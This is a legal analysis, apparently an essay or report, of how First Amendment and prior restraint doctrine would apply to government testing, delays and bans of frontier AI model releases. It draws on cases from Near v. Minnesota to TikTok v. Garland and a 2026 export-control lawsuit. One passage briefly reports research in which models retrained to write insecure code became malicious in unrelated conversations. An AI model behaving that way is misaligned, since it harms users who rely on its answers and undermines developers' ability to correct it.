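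*AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that people would be worse off if the government could decide which answers an AI may give. An advocate quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* says that without First Amendment protection, a government could allow chatbots to produce only text that recognizes two genders. It is hard to imagine a court accepting such a law, which is a good reason to expect courts to give ordinary answers some protection.

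Mark and Scher would protect a model's output as the speech of the person using it, and they doubt that courts will recognize the model itself as a speaker. Someone who asks a model to draft a campaign leaflet and then hands it out is speaking, much as if she had used a word processor. The theory fits this case better than that of an agent that works alone for hours and produces things its user never asked for. It also gives the right to the user, so a developer would have to rely on the user's speech rather than its own.

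Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said at a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) that some of what developers do to create AI systems is expressive, but she rejected both "everything is speech" and "everything's not speech." A court that agreed with her could, for example, protect a developer's decision about how its model should discuss abortion but treat a working attack program as a product.

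The cases since *Garcia* have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. Minnesota passed a law that sets penalties of $500,000 per violation for AI "nudification", which turns an ordinary picture of someone into a realistic nude. xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the law unconstitutionally restricts speech based on its content. The trial court refused to block the law on September 4, mainly because xAI had delayed suing and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On October 2, a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The temporary block is not a final ruling that the images are speech, since appeals courts also weigh the harm each side would suffer while the case continues.

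OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense in a widow's suit alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan a shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers her response. A ruling could address model output more fully than *Garcia* did, but it would concern liability for past harm, not an order to delay a model's release.

In August 2026, a federal trial court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects a social media platform's decisions to block posts but not its recommendations, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticizes the decision. If other courts agree, AI developers will have more trouble arguing that they are speaking whenever their software selects words for a user.

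### The right to receive information

The First Amendment also protects people who want to read or listen. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the readers' rights, so it didn't have to decide whether the foreign authors had any. By the same reasoning, people may have a right to read a chatbot's answers, whether or not the chatbot can be said to speak. Mark and Scher call this perhaps the most compelling argument for protecting AI output.

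However, the readers in *Lamont* wanted magazines and pamphlets that people had written. Mark and Scher point out that people can learn from the sound of a falling tree, but that does not make the sound speech. A court would still have to find that the output is speech, even if it did not need to identify the speaker.

The government can also override the right to receive information. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist who had been refused a visa. The Supreme Court recognized their First Amendment interest but let the refusal stand because the government had given a legitimate reason. That decision rested on the government's unusually broad power over immigration, so it would help the government less against an American developer serving American readers.

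Users would have a weaker complaint about a short delay than about a ban. While OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, the public could still use OpenAI's older models and competitors' models. A security engineer who needed the newest model to find flaws in a hospital's software would have lost more than someone who wanted help with a cover letter.

### Why a rule about capabilities may get intermediate scrutiny

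If a court finds that a restriction affects speech, it must decide how strong the government's justification has to be. Courts use three main levels of scrutiny.

| Level | When it usually applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The rule does not restrict speech | A reasonable connection to a legitimate aim |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its content | An important interest, and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary |
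| Strict scrutiny | The rule singles out speech for its subject or message | A compelling interest, and a rule narrowly tailored to it |

The government nearly always wins under rational basis review and usually loses under strict scrutiny. The middle level is less predictable. (If a rule also requires permission before anyone may speak, the law of prior restraint adds further demands.)

If officials delayed a model because it could break into a hospital's network without human help, they could argue, as in *Corley*, that their reason had nothing to do with any message. In 2015, a federal trial court in Texas accepted a similar argument about Defense Distributed's gun files. According to a case summary by Midpage, the judge treated the files as speech but found the federal export rules content-neutral and likely to pass intermediate scrutiny. If officials delayed a model because it criticized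 the president, a court would apply strict scrutiny and almost certainly rule against them.

A model that explains to its user how to make a nerve agent is harder to classify, because the danger comes from the content of its words. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a group wanted to teach two designated terrorist organizations how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully. The government argued that the ban on supporting such organizations regulated conduct. The Supreme Court applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny, because the group would break the law by communicating a message. It still upheld the ban, giving weight to the government's judgment about terrorism.

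Mark and Scher expect that a system for approving AI models would involve both kinds of rule, and that the government could win even under strict scrutiny if it defined the dangers precisely. The June order's benchmark covers only hacking, so intermediate scrutiny is more likely than it would be for a test of what a model knows about weapons. But part of a model's skill at hacking is explaining software flaws to people. Because the benchmark is classified, the government might have to show it to a judge in private to prove that it measures hacking and not opinions.

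The level of scrutiny could also depend on what officials ask a company to change. OpenAI made undisclosed changes during the GPT-5.6 talks, and any that stopped the model from running attacks would concern its capabilities. If officials had instead pressed the company to alter how the model discussed immigration, a court would have good reason to apply strict scrutiny.

### What *TikTok v. Garland* adds

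The Supreme Court's most useful recent guide is *TikTok v. Garland*, decided in January 2025. Congress had required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the app or lose the services that kept it running in the United States. TikTok and some of its users argued that this violated their freedom of speech, but the Court unanimously upheld the law.

The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. They applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to keep the Chinese government from collecting data on some 170 million American users, regardless of what those users watched or posted. The Court found this interest important and the forced sale suitably tailored to it. The government had also worried that China would secretly manipulate which videos people saw, a concern much more closely tied to content, but the Court was satisfied that Congress would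 have passed the law because of the data alone.

A court could likewise assume that releasing an AI model is speech and go straight to the government's reasons for restricting it. A restriction on one company's model would not automatically get strict scrutiny, since the TikTok law named TikTok and did not get it. The TikTok decision also suggests that judges will accept reasonable predictions about national security before any attack has happened.

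The government should not rely too heavily on TikTok v. Garland. The Court stressed that its decision was narrow and that TikTok was under the influence of a foreign adversary, which OpenAI and Anthropic are not. The risk to users' data also did not depend on what anyone said on the app, while the risk from a model often comes partly from what it writes.

Preventing attacks on hospitals and power companies is plainly an important interest under intermediate scrutiny, but the details of a restriction would also matter. A 13-day limit while officials tested GPT-5.6 would be fairly easy to defend if the testing needed that long. The June 12 directive would be harder to defend because it cut off harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

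In the TikTok case, the justices could also review a statute and a record of what Congress knew. If an official only phones a lab to ask for a delay, a court may have no written reasons to examine, and the government would have more trouble showing that it restricted no more speech than necessary.

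## How the rule against prior restraint applies to model releases

If releasing a model is speech, an official who stops the release in advance imposes a prior restraint, and the Supreme Court applies a heavy presumption that such restraints are unconstitutional. No court has applied that presumption to an AI model. The rest of this section assumes, for the sake of argument, that a release is speech.

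### Why the law treats advance restraint as worse

Until 1695, England licensed printing presses and printers, and nobody could publish without approval from the church or the state, according to Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone concluded that freedom of the press meant freedom from "previous restraints", so a publisher could print what he liked but had to face the consequences if it was illegal.

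American law also limits what the government may punish afterward, but it regards restraint in advance as the greater danger. A prosecutor has to prove a crime to a jury, and by then the public has usually read the words. Under a licensing system, the speaker must stay silent until an official approves, and has to spend time and money to overturn a refusal. Officials whose job is to censor also tend to find things to censor. By 1965, Maryland's highest court had reversed the state film board's disapproval in every reported case.

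Later punishment may work less well for AI than for newspapers. If a new model helps criminals shut down a hospital, fining the developer two years later does not help the patients. That is a reason to allow exceptions to the rule against prior restraint, and the Supreme Court has recognized that there are some since its first case on the subject.

### From a scandal sheet to the Pentagon Papers

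That case concerned *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis paper that in 1927 accused the police chief of taking graft and consorting with gangsters. Minnesota law treated a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. After nine issues, the county attorney sued, and a judge permanently barred the owner, Jay Near, from publishing another such newspaper. If Near had resumed publishing, he would have had to satisfy the judge that the new issue was acceptable or risk up to a year in jail.

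In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for Jay Near, a newspaper publisher whom a state court had barred from publishing "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" material. The Court called this kind of restriction "of the essence of censorship". The officials Near had accused of misconduct could still sue him for libel. The four dissenters thought the rule against prior restraint covered only systems in which an executive official approves publications in advance. Requiring a license to release an AI model would be a prior restraint even on their narrow view.

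The majority also said that during a war, the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops. Such information is specific, an enemy could use it at once, and soldiers would die.

The Court returned to national security in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), usually called the Pentagon Papers case. The Nixon administration wanted to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The newspapers won six to three. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court said only that the government had not met its "heavy burden". All nine justices also wrote separately.

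The test that lawyers usually quote comes from Justice Potter Stewart, whose opinion only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart asked whether disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher attribute the phrase to the Court's unsigned opinion, which overstates its authority. Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. He would not have allowed even a temporary order against publication without that proof.

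White's opinion may be the most useful for AI. He was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but he still voted for the newspapers because he thought this did not justify a restraint, at least without an act of Congress expressly authorizing one. He added that the government might be able to prosecute the newspapers after publication.

The release of a frontier model would rarely meet Stewart's test. A model that can find flaws in hospital software harms nobody until someone uses it for an attack, and the hospital may use it first to fix the flaws. The government would have to show that an attack was nearly certain and would come before the repair.

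### The hydrogen bomb article

The closest parallel in prior restraint law to releasing an AI model with a dangerous capability is the 1979 case over a magazine article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's author, the freelance writer Howard Morland, maintained that his information was already public. The magazine, *The Progressive*, sent the Energy Department a copy on February 27 and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8.

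Judge Robert Warren blocked the secret parts of the article, first with a temporary order and then, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), with a preliminary injunction. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country build the weapon faster by steering it away from some failed approaches, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the weapon required a large industrial base. Warren saw a "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but people could correct that error later, whereas wrongly ruling against the government could result in nuclear war.

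A government lawyer defending a hold on an AI model would use almost the same reasoning. Models good at hacking mostly speed up work that skilled people could already do, such as the 20-hour network attack that Britain's testers set for Mythos. Warren accepted that faster progress can be a harm and that a delay can be valuable even if others will eventually discover the same thing. A month's delay might likewise give a software company time to fix its product.

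The case is weak authority, though, because no appeals court reviewed the injunction. The government gave up after other publications printed the information, and *The Progressive* ran the article that November, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* recounts. The restraint lasted six months and 19 days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*.

Warren also wrote that the "most vital difference" from the Pentagon Papers case was that the Atomic Energy Act specifically prohibited people from disclosing nuclear weapons data in certain circumstances. He added that he would have granted the injunction even without the statute. Congress has passed no comparable law on AI capabilities.

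The restraint was also narrow. The government wanted to remove technical passages, and Warren saw no reason why readers needed them to debate nuclear policy. An order holding back a whole model would be more like closing the magazine. A closer equivalent would be an order requiring the developer to block the model from carrying out attacks while releasing it for everything else. Such an order would work only if the block were reliable, which was the point in dispute when officials shut down Fable.

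Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, thought that the government would struggle to restrain AI research because it had no demonstration of AI destruction comparable to its evidence of what bombs do. The evidence on hacking is stronger now, but breaking into a test network still does not demonstrate destruction on the scale of a nuclear weapon.

### Snepp's signed promise

Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. He later published a book about its activities in South Vietnam without showing it to the agency first. The government sued him but conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information.

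The Supreme Court ruled against him anyway in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). It pointed out that he had signed the agreement voluntarily and did not claim duress. The CIA director also had a statutory duty to protect intelligence sources, and the Court considered the agreement a reasonable way to do so. Because Snepp had breached the trust placed in him, he had to give up his profits from the book. He had received about $60,000 in advances when the government sued.

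Even under this agreement, the CIA could not block publication on its own. If it had objected to a passage and Snepp had insisted on publishing it, the CIA would have had to ask a court for an injunction.

### Rules for licensing systems

Mark and Scher divide prior restraints into two kinds. A classic restraint prohibits a publication outright, like the injunction against *The Progressive*, and courts uphold it only in extreme cases. An administrative restraint requires people to get a license before they speak, and courts can uphold it if the procedure protects the speakers well enough. Mark and Scher think classifying AI research would lead to classic restraints, while a system for approving model releases would be an administrative restraint.

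The distinction reflects the case law, since courts treat a parade permit differently from an injunction against a newspaper. But it can make licensing sound milder than it is, because a developer that fails to get a license is just as barred from releasing its model as one under an injunction.

The leading licensing case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that it would have licensed the film, but it convicted him for not asking. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and set out three safeguards that a film licensing system must have:

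1. The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the Constitution does not protect it.
2. The censor must act within a short, specified period. Any restraint before the court rules must only preserve the status quo, for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's system had none of them. The board had no deadline, and an exhibitor who disagreed with it had to bring the appeal himself. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the exhibitor waited four months for a first ruling and six for a final victory.

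Later cases give a rough idea of what "short" means. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Supreme Court rejected a Chicago ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days before the city had to go to court. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), it accepted limits that gave customs officials 14 days to start a case over seized material and the trial court up to 60 more days to decide it.

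If a court held that a model's release was protected speech, the government would need a strong enough reason to require an AI license, as well as a fair procedure. Brennan, who wrote *Freedman*, explained in the Pentagon Papers case that the film decisions rested on the First Amendment's not protecting obscenity. Good procedures help a court separate protected films from unprotected ones, but they do not by themselves allow officials to stop protected speech. Mark and Scher give this point too little weight in their account of administrative restraints.

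A licensing law must also limit the official's discretion. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), an Ohio city let its mayor decide which newspapers could put newsracks on public property. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because nothing in it kept the mayor from favoring papers that praised him. The newspaper did not have to show that he had. A publisher that needs a permit every year may soften its coverage without being told to, and without a standard to apply, a court cannot easily detect favoritism.

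The test is looser for permit rules that don't depend on what people say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), activists who wanted to hold rallies for legalizing marijuana challenged Chicago's permit requirement for large events in city parks. The Court held unanimously that the *Freedman* safeguards did not apply, because the park district was managing crowded parks, not judging messages. The Court still required clear standards and effective court review, so Mark and Scher are slightly too broad when they cite the case as showing that such schemes need no procedural safeguards. Chicago's rule listed 13 grounds for refusing a permit and required officials to decide within 28 days and explain any refusal.

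### Four ways to hold back a model

The doctrine gives quite different answers depending on how the government goes about it.

| Government action | Is it a prior restraint? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A signed testing agreement | No, if the developer may release without approval | Valid |
| An official request to wait | Only if it carries a threat | Valid as a request, very hard to defend as a threat |
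| An order withdrawing a released model | Yes, because it stops future speech | Probably invalid without a statute and strong evidence |
| A statute requiring a license | Yes | Depends on its standards, deadlines and route to court |

A test is not a prior restraint if the developer can release the model whatever the result. The question is harder if a CAISI agreement contains a promise to wait for the results, and outsiders cannot check whether any does because the texts are unpublished. *Snepp* suggests that a court could enforce such a promise. But Snepp had received the government's secrets, and the CIA had a statutory duty to protect them, whereas a lab submits its own model to an office that Congress has not established by law. A court would probably treat a broken promise as an ordinary contract dispute and would be unlikely to award the government the model's profits. A lab that had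 signed under threat of export controls could also claim duress, which Snepp did not.

*Snepp* fits much better if the National Security Agency shows a lab's engineers a classified benchmark. The government could then insist on reviewing anything the engineers wrote about the benchmark. That would restrict what the lab could say publicly about the test, but not when it could launch the model.

Officials can lawfully ask a developer to delay a release if the request is genuine. If a court found that they had made a threat, however, the government would have almost no defense, because a phone call involves no set standard, deadline or review by a judge. On June 29, Lee described GPT-5.6 as "waiting for government approval". If a court agreed, it would not help the government much that the wait lasted only 13 days, because as far as is publicly known, nobody had set an end date when it began.

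Under the Supreme Court's cases, an order withdrawing a released model could still be a prior restraint even though people have already used the model. Near had published nine issues, and the newspapers had begun to print the Pentagon Papers, before courts ordered them to stop. Those orders were prior restraints because they blocked future publication. Likewise, a model writes a new answer each time someone uses it, so withdrawing it blocks future answers.

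The June 12 directive would have been hard to defend against a prior restraint challenge, whatever its basis in export law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it did not follow a formal testing process or agreed thresholds for danger. Commerce Secretary Lutnick was free to change the list of approved Mythos users, which is close to the discretion that the mayor of Lakewood had. If Anthropic described the software flaws correctly, they were minor and other public models could also find them, so they would fall far short of Stewart's test.

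The government would have two decent replies. First, it could say the directive formally restricted only foreigners, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But Anthropic is American, and so were many of the users who lost access. Second, it could say the order worked. White doubted that an injunction could do much good once copies of the Pentagon Papers had spread, whereas Anthropic could switch off a model on its own servers. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would be nearly as futile as the one against *The Progressive*.

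### A license with a 30-day hold and a secret benchmark

Suppose Congress passed a law requiring developers to submit every frontier model to the National Security Agency and wait 30 days before releasing it. The agency would score the model on a classified benchmark. If the score was above a classified threshold, the developer would need a license to release the model. The developer could sue if the agency refused to grant one. Suppose also that a lab submitted its model on April 1 and was refused a license on April 30.

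The law fails the first *Freedman* safeguard because the lab has to sue and persuade a judge that the agency was wrong, without knowing what the benchmark measured. Congress could partly fix this by letting the lab release its model on May 1 unless the government had gone to court. The government would also have to prove its case in a proceeding where both sides could argue. The lab could not answer the evidence if only the judge saw the benchmark, but lawyers with security clearances could see it on the lab's behalf, as they already do in some criminal trials.

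On the second safeguard, 30 days falls between the 14 days that the Supreme Court accepted for customs seizures and the 50 or more that it rejected in a Chicago case. A court might accept 30 days because the tests are complicated, but it would be less likely to if the 30 days restarted whenever the lab changed the model, since labs keep adjusting their models until launch. The hold in this example can also last longer than 30 days, because after a refusal the lab must wait until it wins in court.

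The law also fails the third safeguard, because it sets no deadline for the judge's decision. Even a promise of a quick hearing would not be enough. Chicago's courts had a rule that film cases should be heard within five days of the exhibitor's answer, but no deadline for the decision. The trial judge in *Teitel* said that people with broken heads and fractured legs mattered more than "bleeding hearts", so he was going to have the rule changed.

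The secret threshold creates a separate problem under *Lakewood*. The agency could raise the threshold for a company it liked and lower it for one it did not, and nobody outside would know. A fixed test score could leave officials less discretion than a film censor has, but only if someone can check that they have not changed the score. The agency could publish the standard and keep only the test questions secret, as Tillipman wants for federal purchasing. For example, Congress could require a license for a model that can break into a defended company network without human help in a given share of attempts.

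Submitting models early could solve the timing problem. In *Freedman*, the Court suggested that exhibitors could submit films early enough for a court to rule before opening night. Labs also plan their launches in advance. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for 18 days before it delivered its final report. If government testers took the same time, they would have to go to court by April 19, leaving the judge 12 days before the planned launch on May 1, which is tight but possible. The Pentagon Papers case went from the first newspaper article to a Supreme Court decision in 17 days.

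### Safety review or censorship?

The government's best reply is that the rule against prior restraint should not apply, because a test of hacking ability is a product safety review. Mark and Scher compare approval of AI models to federal certification of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. They argue that safety tests aim to contain dangerous conduct and do not censor what a model says. An official can test whether a model can break into a practice network without evaluating the opinions it expresses.

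The case law partly supports this reply. In *Lakewood*, the Supreme Court observed that cities rarely manage to censor anyone through building permits, even though newspapers need buildings. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), it allowed courts to follow their ordinary timetables when reviewing decisions on adult business licenses that depended on "neutral and nondiscretionary criteria". In 2003, the California Supreme Court reviewed an order that stopped a man from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. According to Justia, the court held that only "content-based injunctions" are prior restraints, and it treated this one as content-neutral because the order protected a trade secret.

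Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, takes the opposite view. In an article published by Encode, an AI policy group, he suggests that government oversight of model releases could amount to prior restraint, because information technologies raise special First Amendment concerns. English history partly supports his view. England's licensing system covered the printing press itself, which could print sermons as well as rebel pamphlets. Similarly, a hold on a frontier model stops a machine that mostly produces lawful text.

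England licensed presses to control what people printed, but an inspector who closes a print shop because its wiring might start a fire is not censoring anyone. A test of a model's hacking ability looks more like the wiring inspection, provided the inspector cannot use it as an excuse for censorship. The comparison is weaker for a test of what a model will say about nerve agents, because the danger there lies in the model's words.

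It also gets weaker if officials demand changes to the model. Mark and Scher concede that retraining can have unintended side effects. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models sometimes became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. A lab that retrained a model to pass a hacking test might therefore change how it answers questions about politics or medicine. The change would be accidental, but users would still get different answers because of a government rule.

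The government might also argue that a release is commercial speech, since most federal appeals courts do not apply the prior restraint doctrine to commercial speech, according to Justia. This argument is poor because commercial speech mainly means advertising, and newspapers keep their protection even though readers pay for them.

On balance, the product safety argument should succeed for a test that measures only hacking, uses fixed criteria and leads to a short hold. A court would then probably apply something like the *Thomas* test. But Congress would be taking a risk if it relied on that, because *Thomas* concerned where and when people could hold a rally. The activists could make their case for marijuana elsewhere in the meantime, while a lab without a license could not release its model anywhere.

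### What a licensing statute would need

The safer course is to write a law that would satisfy *Freedman* even if a court turned out not to require it. Such a law would have these features:

- Congress itself authorizes the restraint and records the evidence for it. White thought this might have changed his vote in the Pentagon Papers case, and the lack of a statute is one of the main complaints that the Center for American Progress makes about the current system.
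- The law defines the danger narrowly and publishes the standard, though the test questions may stay secret.
- Officials get one fixed period for testing, which they cannot extend or restart.
- The developer may release the model when the period ends unless the government has gone to court.
- The government has to prove the danger to a judge, and cleared lawyers for the developer can see the evidence.
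- The judge must rule by a set date and choose the narrowest order that works, such as a block on certain uses.

The FRONTIER Act meets some of these conditions because it defines catastrophic risk specifically and its orders expire. It does not require a license for every model, so most releases would not need permission. But the developer itself would have to request a hearing and then take the case to federal court. A provisional order could last 45 days, nearly as long as Chicago's film ordinance allowed. If a court applied *Freedman* strictly, the bill could fail on both points.

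Even a well-drafted law would face the objection that Brennan raised. Maryland's censors had to prove that a film was obscene, and obscenity is a recognized category of unprotected speech. No such category covers software that is good at hacking. The government would have to persuade the judge either that it was restricting what the model does rather than the content of its output, or that the danger was grave enough to justify restraining protected speech.

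Congress could avoid most of these problems by requiring developers to submit models for testing without making them delay release. *Freedman* allows a state to require exhibitors to submit every film in advance, and the constitutional difficulty begins when the exhibitor has to wait. Under such a law, a developer would have to give officials access some weeks before launch but could still release the model on schedule. If the testers found something alarming, the government could ask a judge for an emergency order blocking the release, as it did nine days after *The Progressive* sent in its article. The government would have to meet the demanding standard for a classic prior restraint, but only for the rare model that seemed to justify seeking an order.

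## Who can challenge the arrangement in court

Federal courts decide disputes only when someone with a real injury sues over something the law lets a judge review. Pre-release testing has produced few such disputes. Only one lawsuit is publicly known to have challenged the June 12 directive, and it ended before the judge ruled on anything. A second suit seeks the text of the framework but will not determine whether the framework is lawful.

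### Why developers have not sued

Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff has standing to sue if it has suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court ruling could remedy. OpenAI lost 13 days of public sales when it held back GPT-5.6. But it agreed to wait, so the government would argue that OpenAI caused its own loss. OpenAI would then have to argue that officials coerced it, which it has shown no wish to do.

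A developer that planned to refuse a test might sue before officials punished it. The Supreme Court allowed such a suit in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), in which an anti-abortion group feared prosecution under an Ohio law against false campaign statements, because the group could show a credible threat of enforcement. An AI developer would have more trouble showing such a threat, because no law forbids it to release an untested model. Its best evidence would be the July warning to Congress by Kessler, the head of the export bureau.

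Developers also have business reasons to stay out of court. Anthropic had a clear injury in June and was already suing over the Pentagon's designation, yet it is not known to have sued over the directive. When one of its customers did, Anthropic repeated an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Not suing may have been sensible, since Anthropic had both models back within 18 days and a lawsuit could easily have taken longer. But a negotiated settlement sets no legal precedent for other developers to rely on.

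### Requests and designations

Most challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute that lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary decisions. Courts can generally review only "final agency action". An action is final under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision determines someone's rights or obligations or has other legal consequences.

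A request to delay a launch will usually fail the second part of that test. The White House's best defense is its statement that companies make their own release decisions. A plaintiff also might not know which agency to sue. Axios reported that reviews under the framework would involve various officials rather than a single office, and the president is not an agency under the APA.

A designation as a covered frontier model comes closer to being final. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Corps told a peat-mining company that its land contained waters protected by federal law. The Supreme Court let the company challenge that finding because the opposite finding would have shielded it from government enforcement suits for five years. A developer loses no comparable protection when the National Security Agency designates its model. But if other agencies began refusing to buy designated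 models that the government hasn't tested, the designation would have practical consequences, and the developer would have a better argument for review.

The government cannot avoid review just by choosing an informal format. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, concluded that a press release announcing that the Commerce Department would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a "rule". GAO was applying a law that requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, so its opinion does not bind a court deciding whether something is final agency action.

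Someone who claims that officials violated the Constitution may not need to show final agency action. In *Trudeau v. FTC* (2006), the D.C. Circuit held that courts could hear a television salesman's First Amendment claim over an agency press release, though he lost the case. A developer with evidence of a threat would therefore find a coercion claim the most promising way to challenge an informal request.

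Another obstacle is the clause in the June 2026 order disclaiming enforceable rights. If the NSA kept a model for 45 days instead of 30, for example, the developer could not sue to enforce the order's time limit. It might still sue for breach of contract if its testing agreement had the same limit and was legally binding. The clause is standard in executive orders, and it does not protect officials who break a statute or violate the Constitution.

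Even if a court could review the government's decision, a developer would struggle to show that the NSA had scored its model incorrectly on a classified benchmark. The closest precedent is *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014). President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. In a dispute over the benchmark, there might be very little unclassified evidence.

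### Limits on suits over export controls

The June 12 directive would have been much easier to describe as final, because it required Anthropic to get a license immediately and willful violations of export law can lead to prison. But under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, the APA's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review do not apply to functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act. A plaintiff therefore cannot use the APA to argue that the Commerce Department acted arbitrarily or should have invited public comment.

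Constitutional claims remain available because courts do not assume that Congress meant to exclude them unless it says so clearly. A plaintiff can also claim that the department acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. A Lawfare article about fees on chip exports likewise says that the export statute withdraws APA review but leaves room for challenges to the agency's authority.

These challenges rarely succeed. FedEx complained that export rules made it responsible for the contents of packages it could not realistically inspect. The company said it had to stop serving some foreign customers or risk penalties, according to the trial court's opinion in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020). The trial court dismissed the case, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed in 2022. The appeals court was willing to consider whether the department had exceeded its powers, but it required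 FedEx to show more than an ordinary mistake in reading the statute.

Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, lost a similar case that year. The department had restricted exports to it over alleged forced labor, and the company argued that the statute did not allow controls based on human rights. The court upheld the refusal to suspend the restriction, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court described *ultra vires* claims as a "Hail Mary pass". The challenger must show that the agency acted entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific statutory prohibition.

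That standard would help the government in a dispute over whether answering a prompt is an export. The department's reading looks weak, and a court applying the APA might well reject it, but a court looking only for an extreme error could let it stand. The House members' complaint that the department skipped required steps might have a better chance of succeeding, if the statute clearly makes those steps mandatory. The government would reply that Section 4817 also allows what the Harvard Law Review piece calls "interim controls" on emerging technology.

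### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Legion LegalTech, a small company in San Jose, makes software that helps lawyers draft court papers. Its founder, Arthur Rothrock, is a litigator who also writes some of the code, and its other developers are in Canada. Rothrock states in a sworn declaration (*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, 2026) that he learned of the June 12 directive when his access to Fable 5 stopped while he was working. He had four large projects under way, and two of the company's engineers were also using the model.

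Legion sued in Washington on June 23 and asked for a preliminary injunction to suspend the directive during the case. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It claimed that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and that it violated the APA. Section 4821 would have been a direct obstacle to the APA claim.

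Legion had a good case for standing. The directive barred its Canadian developers by nationality, and Legion had lost a working tool. Courts accept that the government can cause an injury through another company's predictable reaction. It was very predictable that Anthropic would cut off everyone, because it could not quickly sort its users by nationality. Legion could have made this point if the government had argued that Anthropic, not the Commerce Department, chose to cut off Americans too. If the court had set the directive aside, Anthropic would probably have restored the service.

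It was less clear that Legion needed an emergency order. In its complaint, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". In a later, more measured statement, Rothrock called the 18-day loss of the company's most capable model "a compounding competitive injury", but he said Legion had not yet launched a product that depended on Fable. If it had, its customers would have lost the product in the middle of live court cases. The difference would have mattered to a judge, because a preliminary injunction requires a showing of likely irreparable harm.

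The government withdrew the directive on June 30, a week after Legion sued. No public evidence shows that the lawsuit caused the withdrawal. Officials had been talking to Anthropic throughout and had already allowed some organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26. Legion voluntarily dismissed the case once its access was restored, and the court never ruled on the directive.

Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). That question is still open, and Legion could probably sue again if the government issued another such order, because a plaintiff that drops a case this early can normally refile it.

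### Whether Legion could have kept going

A case becomes moot when a court can no longer give the plaintiff any useful relief. The government would have argued that this happened on June 30, since there was no directive left to set aside. But under the voluntary cessation doctrine, a defendant that stops the challenged conduct must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to recur. This prevents a defendant from stopping when sued, waiting for the court to dismiss the case, and starting again.

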